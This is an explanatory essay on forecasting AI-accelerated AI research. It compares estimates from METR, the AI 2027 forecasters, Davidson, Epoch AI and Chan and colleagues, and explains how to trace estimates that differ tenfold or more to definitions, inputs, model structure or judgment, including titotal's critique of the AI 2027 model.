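A company's own figures can understate its progress as well as exaggerate it. Readers may suspect exaggeration for the benefit of investors, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report came out. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared a risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public version understated the acceleration.

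### Data that would make the comparison decisive

Nearly every figure from inside the laboratories comes from the companies themselves, which also chose the definitions. These figures include the number of agents, their running time, the share of work that Claude leads and the amount of merged code. METR's estimate of pace is the main exception, but it depends on Anthropic's data and benchmarks, and outsiders can't repeat METR's analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish defends the redactions, arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

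Even without the redactions, it would be unclear how much of the speed-up AI caused, because Anthropic changed its models, staff and compute at the same time. A company could settle much of this by randomly assigning comparable projects to teams that use either the newest model or one from a year earlier. It would give both groups the same compute and measure how much each improves the efficiency of a training run. Comparing against an older model is more practical than comparing against no AI, because researchers are now unwilling to work without AI. Repeating the trial with each generation of models would show how the speed-up changes as agents improve, which Cunningham and colleagues also need to know to estimate the feedback.

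For labour, the missing figure is the share of compute that runs AI researchers. Anthropic's new measurements include how it allocates compute, but the published result is the share of research compute that went to safety work, about 6% in a sample week in July. This is unrelated to the 6% that Dean assigns to running AI researchers. If a company published the share that runs AI researchers, the number of hours its agents spent working rather than waiting, and the time their successful tasks would have taken humans, measurements could replace two of the weakest assumptions in AI 2027.

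Pauses make the pace of progress harder to measure. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model on 7 August, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads the company analysed fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Total compute for that work barely changed and researchers kept using agents, but the company's best model was getting far less training. Comparing OpenAI's labour with its progress over those weeks would therefore underestimate how much the labour could achieve. Records of the dates of such restrictions and the amount of compute affected would let readers distinguish deliberate slowdowns from those caused by difficulties in the research.

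## Interpreting estimates that differ by factors of ten or more

Companies keep most of the decisive data private, so even careful forecasters still arrive at estimates of what appears to be the same quantity that differ by a factor of ten or more. A gap that large is not enough reason to reject both estimates. The forecasters may disagree about a single input, or they may have used the same name for different quantities.

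### Finding the factor that causes the gap

The following steps work for any two estimates that someone produced by multiplying.

1. Convert both to the same unit, date and scope, such as researcher-equivalents in one company in March 2027.
2. Write each as a product of the same factors. Where one forecaster leaves a factor out, enter 1.
3. Divide each factor by its counterpart in the other estimate, and take the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A tenfold difference gives 1 and a twofold difference gives 0.3.
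4. Add up the logarithms. The total is the gap in factors of ten, and each factor's share of the total shows where to look first.
5. Ask whether the largest difference comes from a definition, an input, the structure of the model or a judgment.
6. Work out whether closing the gap would change the conclusion.

The procedure uses logarithms because the factors multiply. If one factor differs a hundredfold and another tenfold, the gap is a thousandfold, and the hundredfold factor accounts for two-thirds of it on a log scale. A negative logarithm means that a factor narrows the gap. Two estimates can therefore agree even when their factors differ widely in opposite directions, so the procedure is also worth trying on estimates that match.

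In AI 2027, the research staff becomes thirty times as numerous and thirty times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a speed-up of 7 × 3 = 21 from this, before adjusting for skill and sameness. Chan and colleagues use a growth equation that combines numbers and speed into a single labour term and raises it to the power 1.40. With 30 × 30 = 900 times the labour, their equation gives a speed-up of about 13,700. Chan and colleagues don't make this forecast themselves, because they start from today's pace and leave out the initial jump.

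| Change in the staff | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Equation of Chan and colleagues | Ratio | Logarithm | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty times the speed | 7 | 117 | 17 | 1.22 | 43% |
| Thirty times the number | 3 | 117 | 39 | 1.59 | 57% |
| Both | 21 | 13,700 | 650 | 2.81 | 100% |

The two estimates of what labour can do differ by a factor of 650, but comparing only the headline results would not reveal this. One result is about a year from superhuman coders to superintelligence, and the other is a tenfold acceleration within a year and a half.

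### Definitions, inputs, structure and judgment

Gaps that come from definitions are the easiest to close, because nobody has to change their mind about the world. For instance, part of the ninefold gap between two conversions of tokens into researchers came from the choice between eight-hour and 24-hour working days. Definitions can also mislead forecasters. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every possible task was 2047, but the median date for all occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116. If machines could do every task better than people, they could presumably do every job, so the respondents can't have had good reasons for a 69-year difference. The answers also changed a great deal depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of an event by a given year or for the year by which it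 would reach a given probability, so some disagreement among forecasters comes from how the question is asked.

Even enormous differences in inputs can be easy to settle. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, a reply to a critic by the scenario's forecasters, Kokotajlo recalls that Ted Sanders of OpenAI gave a median estimate for the cost of running transformative AI that was eight to ten orders of magnitude above the cost of running GPT-4. Kokotajlo thought this was far too high. Once he had found the number, the two could argue about it instead of about whether transformative AI was near.

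Models with the same inputs can still produce different estimates because their structures differ. In GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, investment drives software research, whereas in Davidson's older model better software feeds directly into further research. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that this makes GATE's acceleration weaker. Changing GATE's inputs would not add the direct feedback from software to research.

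The AI Futures Project analysed why two of its own models gave different dates for the arrival of a superhuman coder. With Lifland's median inputs, the model behind AI 2027 gave January 2027, and its replacement gave December 2031. The project attributes the five-year difference as follows.

| Change to the model | Delay | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| New estimates of parameters, mostly for the time horizon | About 1 year | Input |
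| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | About 1 year | Input |
| Less speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder | About 2 years | Structure |
| Experiment compute included as well as labour | About 1 year | Structure |

The sorting in the last column is approximate because part of the two-year change came from correcting a bug. But model structure accounts for about three of the five years, so most of the difference would have remained even with better data for the old model.

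Two people who share definitions, inputs and structure can still differ in judgment because they weigh the evidence differently. This is the hardest cause to deal with, and people often blame it too early. It also helps to check whether an author meant the disputed figure as a judgment. Lifland told AXRP that the AI 2027 team tried to say what was most likely on the most important points, then filled in many details that they knew were individually unlikely, so a critic who shows that one of those details is improbable isn't disagreeing with them.

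### A hidden disagreement about extra researchers

The largest factor in the 650-fold gap was the effect of having thirty times as many researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect this to triple the pace of research, which implies a parallelisation exponent of 0.32. With an exponent of 1.40, the pace would rise 117-fold. The two exponents may reflect opposite views on whether research can be divided among many people.

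Most of the gap comes from how the two estimates treat experiment compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that its supply is fixed and is the main limit on research, so their factor of 3 is the benefit of adding people who have to share the same chips. Chan and colleagues leave compute out of their equation for simplicity, and their 1.40 comes from years in which the supply of chips grew along with the number of researchers. They explain in a note that they want the returns to labour with compute roughly constant, which the historical figure doesn't measure.

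The exponent can be roughly corrected for compute, which accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in Ho and Whitfill's data on OpenAI. If research effort depends on labour and compute in proportion to what the company spends on each, the exponent for adding labour alone is a third of the exponent for adding both. The exponent of 1.40 then becomes 0.47, and thirty times the staff makes research 4.9 times as fast. A second correction lowers the original exponent to 1, because values above 1 don't allow for duplicated work. With both corrections, the exponent is 0.33.

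| Corrections, in order | Exponent | Speed-up from thirty times the staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.40 | 117 |
| Fixed compute | 0.47 | 4.9 |
| Fixed compute, then no exponent above 1 | 0.33 | 3.1 |
| No exponent above 1 | 1.00 | 30 |
| No exponent above 1, then fixed compute | 0.33 | 3.1 |

How much of the 39-fold gap is due to fixed compute depends on the order in which the two corrections are made. On a logarithmic scale, correcting for fixed compute closes 87% of the gap if done first and 62% if done second. Both figures are valid, because each correction changes the exponent to which the other applies. When a model combines its parts in this way, reporting the range is safer than reporting a single percentage.

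Both routes give 3.1, almost the same as Kokotajlo and Lifland's 3. The match is partly luck, since their range runs from 1.5 to 6. But people whose estimates appear to differ 39-fold could hold compatible views about research and disagree only about whether the company gets more chips.

However, reconciling the estimates by holding compute fixed also cuts r, the returns to research effort, to a third, as in Ho and Whitfill's own calculation. It would fall from 1.39 to 0.46, too low to sustain an acceleration. Anyone who relies on the equation and explains the gap by fixed compute also has to assume fixed compute when calculating how fast progress accelerates.

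### The dispute over r

Kokotajlo and Lifland put r at about 4. By their account, Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and had fallen to 1.2 by early 2025. An r of about 4 can be consistent with an exponent of only 0.32 for extra staff because the feedback in AI 2027 comes mainly from better researchers rather than more of them. With that exponent, making research five times as fast would take almost 150 times the staff, while Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the same gain from replacing median researchers with the best ones.

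Their figure of 4 comes from that replacement. In their median case, the step from an automated median researcher to one as good as the best raises cumulative effort from 10 years to 15, or by 0.58 doublings, while the pace of research grows fivefold, or 2.32 doublings. Dividing 2.32 by 0.58 gives 4. (Their medians for the next step imply a lower value, 2.8, because beyond the best human they count only gains in judgment about experiments.)

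If that step took 10 years instead of 5, effort would double and r would be 2.3, which Kokotajlo and Lifland note is close to Davidson's 2022 guess. Their 80% interval for the step is 1 to 25 years, which corresponds to values of r from 17 down to 1.3. Their uncertainty about this one input therefore covers almost all of their disagreement with Davidson, whose latest guess of 1.2 is just outside that range.

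#### Measuring efficiency or capability

Kokotajlo and Lifland trace the disagreement to how one counts new abilities. Davidson mainly measures efficiency, such as how much less training compute the algorithms of 2025 need to match an AI from 2015. They call this measuring down. Measuring up means estimating how much more compute the algorithms of 2015 would need to match an AI from 2025. That number could be far larger, because old methods may scale poorly to new abilities. In their example, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and never play as well as the best computer programs.

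Davidson doubles his estimate of r to allow for this, and Kokotajlo and Lifland think doubling isn't enough. They are right that efficiency alone misses something important. But an argument in which the old method might never catch up gives no finite value for r, so it supports a figure above Davidson's but not specifically 4. If the 1.2 already includes the doubling, the original estimate of 0.6 would have to be multiplied by nearly seven to reach 4, and nobody has measured such an adjustment.

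Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, are more sceptical. As Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise their case, r is probably near or below 1 after allowing for experiment compute and data, and even if it began above 1, it would soon fall below 1, before software became ten times as efficient. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that these limits matter but expect r to stay well above 1, for the same reasons as before.

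#### What the AI 2027 team changed

The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 no longer uses r. It reports how long each doubling of AI's contribution to the pace of research takes compared with the one before. To put the two models in the same unit, suppose that the pace is proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power r. For the pace to double, effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and the company then supplies further effort twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

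2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. In the new model's median case, each takes 20% longer if better judgment about experiments is the only source of improvement. That corresponds to an r of about 0.8.

The last column of the table applies the values to AI 2027. It gives the time the pace would take to rise from 25 to 250 times the human pace, starting from 15 years of cumulative effort.

| Source | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months from 25 to 250 times |
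|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 5 years from median to best | 4 | 59% | 2 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 10 years | 2.3 | 68% | 4 |
| Davidson, 2022 | 2 | 71% | 5 |
| Davidson, by early 2025 | 1.2 | 89% | 11 |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025, judgment only | About 0.8 | 120% | 28 |

The AI 2027 team's later median is below Davidson's 1.2, on the other side of the threshold. This comparison makes the new model look slower than it is, because the model also includes growth in compute and continuing gains from coding. The team is also very uncertain. In 38% of its simulations the doublings get shorter, and in 17% they shorten at least as fast as in the old model.

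The team attributes most of the change to its new estimate of how quickly AI improves at judging experiments. It has replaced the figure of 4, which no longer represents its view.

### The dispute over the ceiling

Forecasters also disagree about how efficient software could ever become. GATE's default ceiling is 10,000 times today's efficiency, while the default in Davidson's model is 10¹² times today's efficiency, a hundred million times higher.

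Kokotajlo and Lifland consider 10,000 far too low because they expect a lot of room for improvement. The first AI systems to automate research may still learn less efficiently than people do, and the human brain has known inefficiencies. They guess that the best possible human researcher is about as far above today's geniuses as those geniuses are above their ordinary colleagues, by analogy with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. A thousand or a million Earths might produce someone ten times as good at choosing experiments, and nonhuman minds could be better still.

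They call this highly speculative, and it concerns a researcher's skill, while the two ceilings concern software efficiency. The argument makes it unlikely that progress would stop exactly at the human maximum, but it gives no basis for choosing between a ceiling of 10⁴ and one of 10¹².

Erdil and Barnett's argument also leads to a low figure, but for a different reason. If each improvement gets harder faster than the workforce grows, the acceleration stops long before software reaches any physical limit. Davidson's 2023 model, for example, gave a 65% chance of a self-sustaining acceleration from software alone, and in the median case where that happened, effective compute grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000. That is less than GATE's ceiling and far below Davidson's own.

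The hundred-million-fold gap between the two ceilings is also much smaller when measured in doublings, the unit that matters for timing. A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings, and 10¹² is about 40. At the recent rate of one doubling every four and a half months, software would reach the two ceilings in 5 and 15 years. Chan and colleagues' tenfold acceleration takes about nine doublings, so it fits under both. A scenario in which software improves 150,000-fold in a year exceeds GATE's ceiling of 10,000. The ceiling can therefore be ignored for the early part of AI 2027, provided that r doesn't fall much as the limit approaches, but it matters for the later part.

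### How errors combine

Multiplying the worst cases for every input exaggerates the uncertainty in a product. Suppose an estimate multiplies three factors, and its author is 90% sure that each is within a factor of ten of its central value. Multiplying the extremes gives a thousandfold error either way, but all three factors would have to be badly wrong in the same direction to produce it.

If the errors are independent, their widths combine on the logarithmic scale like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

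√(1² + 1² + 1²) = 1.73, and 10^1.73 = 54.

The product is then uncertain by a factor of 54 either way. If each factor follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the product has about a 0.2% chance of exceeding a thousand times its central estimate.

One of Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts can be used to test this method. They multiply a survey answer of 5 (90% interval 1.25 to 20) by exactly 2, and then by a skill factor of 2.5 (interval 1.25 to 5), which gives 25. Within these intervals, the survey answer can be off by a factor of four in either direction, and the skill factor by a factor of two. Combining these as above gives a factor of 4.7, or an interval of about 5 to 118. Their simulation gives 5 to 112. Multiplying the ends of the intervals together would have given 3 to 200.

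#### Errors that go together

Inputs often share a cause, so their errors tend to be in the same direction. If three inputs each span a factor of ten and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their product spans √(3 + 6ρ) factors of ten. The range is 54-fold with no correlation, about 280-fold with a correlation of 0.5, and about 620-fold with 0.8. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume a correlation of 0.8 between two of their estimates of how long human-only research would take.

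Errors in the estimates for successive steps can also cancel. A superhuman coder with good judgment about experiments takes longer to build from an automated median researcher, but then takes less time to develop into a superhuman researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore expect the lengths of those two steps to be negatively correlated, which makes their sum less uncertain than the separate estimates suggest.

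The correlation between arrival date and later speed matters when a reader takes the date from one forecast and the speed from another. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, 17% of all runs have a feedback as strong as the old model's. Among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, the share is 35%, because the same conditions that bring it early also make the later stages fast. A reader who assumes a 2027 arrival but uses the overall 17% therefore understates the simulated probability of such strong feedback. Kokotajlo himself isn't sure the correlation has the right sign. He suggests that if the coder arrives late, companies will have accumulated so many chips that the transition could be extremely fast.

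#### Medians and means

When an estimate could be wrong by large factors, its mean is much higher than its median, because overestimates are bounded by zero and underestimates have no such limit. For a lognormal distribution,

mean = median × e^(σ²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. A 90% interval of tenfold either way means σ is 1.4 and the mean is 2.7 times the median. With three such factors, independent of each other, the mean is 19 times the median, and only 11% of outcomes exceed it.

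Applying this to the estimate of 20 million AI researchers, which Chan and colleagues treat as uncertain about tenfold either way, would give a mean of about 53 million. The median is better for saying what will probably happen, but adding up expected costs across many cases requires the mean, which depends mostly on the upper tail, where the evidence is weakest. Two forecasters with identical beliefs can differ 19-fold if one quotes a median and the other a mean.

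### When a gap matters

A tenfold gap in the size of a workforce sounds decisive, but chips can close it fairly quickly. Dean projects that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, a company that can run only a tenth of the workforce in a scenario will be able to run all of it after

log 10 / log 3.4 = 1.9 years.

If growth slowed to twofold a year, the delay would be 3.3 years. Either delay would falsify a scenario about 2027, but would give little reassurance that such a workforce couldn't exist within a decade.

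How much these differences affect the pace of research depends on the parallelisation exponent. With an exponent of 0.4, a workforce ten times as large makes progress 2.5 times as fast, and one a hundred times as large, the full range Chan and colleagues allow, makes it only 6.3 times as fast. With their exponent of 1.40, a workforce ten times as large would make progress 25 times as fast. It therefore makes sense to settle the exponent before debating the headcount.

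A small gap between estimates can matter more than a large one if the conclusion changes at some value inside it. An r of 1.2 is only 50% higher than an r of 0.8, but the acceleration fades at 0.8 and sustains itself at 1.2. More than tripling r, from 1.2 to 4, changes only the speed of the acceleration. Before investigating a gap, one should find the nearest value at which the conclusion would change and check which side of it each estimate falls on.

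### What to do with a gap that remains

**Averaging** works best when the estimates are of the same quantity and their errors are independent. The geometric mean is the natural choice for quantities that multiply. In the dispute about extra researchers, the geometric mean of 3 and 117 is 19, but nobody holds that view, and the two figures measure different things because only one assumes fixed compute. Averaging can also give weight to an estimate that its own authors reject. Kokotajlo and Lifland give three figures for a superhuman researcher, 417, 26 and 24, and set the 417 aside, but the geometric mean of all three is 64.

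Averaging an input is particularly risky near a threshold. Suppose r is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.6. Using the average, 1.2, the model predicts a self-sustaining acceleration, although there is an even chance that none will happen. Running the model separately with each value and combining the results shows both possible outcomes.

One can instead treat the gap as a measure of uncertainty and adopt a range that covers both estimates. This is more honest than picking a side, but the range may still be too narrow. Two forecasters who use the same survey or growth equation can agree closely and both be wrong. Kokotajlo and Lifland's interval of 3.4 to 10 for the superhuman coder multiplier, for example, covers only the uncertainty within the model, and they say their actual uncertainty is larger.

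Distrusting the model is reasonable when modest changes in an input produce absurd changes in the result. An interval from 2.4 to a million years of human-only research reflects the formula more than the research itself. Forecasters do adjust for errors they can't identify. The model behind AI 2027 gave Lifland a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, and he moved his own forecast to 2030 because he expected mistakes. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to right. With the new model, he moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, again mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and possible data shortages.

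Such an adjustment can also make a forecast less cautious. The chance that the step from automated coding to superintelligence takes less than three years was 43% in the model. Lifland raised it to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the rest of the economy. Anyone who distrusts a model should say in which direction it is likely to be wrong, because otherwise they can use their distrust to support whatever they already believed.

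The remaining option is to plan for several cases without choosing among them. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments keep emergency plans for a variety of scenarios of extreme AI progress, including ones with large effects on jobs, geopolitical instability or loss of control. They also want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, which would help show which case was developing. Planning for several cases costs more than preparing for one forecast, so it suits decisions where some preparations are cheap or useful in every case.

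### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model that AI 2027's forecasters used to forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive. Titotal's central objection was that people should not base life decisions on a model unless it has strong conceptual justification or has been tested against existing data, and that this one met neither condition. The objection also applies to estimates of the size of the workforce and the speed of the later transition, which the critique didn't address.

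The most important specific criticism concerned the shape of the curve that the model used to extrapolate METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. The model gave substantial weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whether it starts at fifteen minutes or a billionth of a second. Titotal also showed that very different curves fit the past data, and that the model fitted the past badly when run backwards.

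In their reply, the forecasters agreed that many curves fit, that their argument for the shape was underdeveloped, and that they had combined parts of a second model poorly. The bad fit to the past was largely due to a bug, which they said made their median nine months too early. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

The forecasters still defend the shape of their curve. METR defines the length of a task as the time it takes a human, so an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. They argue that to reach this with a finite amount of compute, the doublings must eventually become easier. They also argue that going from a task of 1,000 years to one of 2,000 requires fewer new skills than going from one minute to two. They now think they should have given such curves more than the original 45% weight. This is a good argument that the horizon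 will eventually rise very steeply, but it doesn't show that the process has begun or that 10% is the right rate. A forecast for the next few years depends on both.

Fixing all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, along with some smaller ones, moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%, which is still far too high to dismiss. The forecasters call revisions of this size normal and cite Davidson's model, where correcting some inputs moved the date for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030. Counted from publication in April 2025, the wait in Lifland's forecast almost doubled, from 28 months to 55. An error of that size is small for an order-of-magnitude check but serious for a scenario with a year in its title.

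#### Whether to use such wide estimates

The argument for using estimates that vary this widely is that decisions depend on a forecast even when nobody states one. Lifland gives the example of whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. Someone who ignores AI because it is too speculative is in effect assuming that it will change little for decades, while someone who avoids all long commitments is assuming that it may change everything soon. Lifland agrees with Titotal's recommendation to make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, but points out that it is incomplete without probabilities. An equal chance of human-level AI in each of the next 1,000 years is also extreme uncertainty, but would justify very different plans from a 10% chance within five years.

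Publishing even a rough estimate also lets other people find its errors. Titotal could find the bug because the forecasters had released their code. If they had relied on intuition to predict that superhuman coders would arrive in 2027, they might have made the same mistake, and nobody could have corrected it.

The objection to detailed calculations is that they can persuade people more than they should. A simulation with many inputs looks like evidence even if its authors guessed most of them, and a reader may never learn which curve produced the result. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal on the forum LessWrong, repeats the complaint that a curve the team showed the public did not match the one in its simulations. It praises the technical investigation but describes titotal as much too confident about the philosophical conclusions.

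A detailed model has to do better than a simple one, such as continuing METR's trend at a constant rate. The forecasters defend their approach by saying that modelling combined with intuition is better than intuition alone, which is probably true but doesn't show that the detail helps. In the AI Futures Project's newer model, switching to a constant rate delays Kokotajlo's date for the automation of coding by five years, to 2034. If he also assumes the faster doubling time of about four months seen recently, the date is 2030. Two plausible readings of one trend therefore give dates four years apart, before any of the model's other assumptions are considered. Someone using the forecast to choose a career or set a policy should see both dates and know that no simulation has shown which is right.
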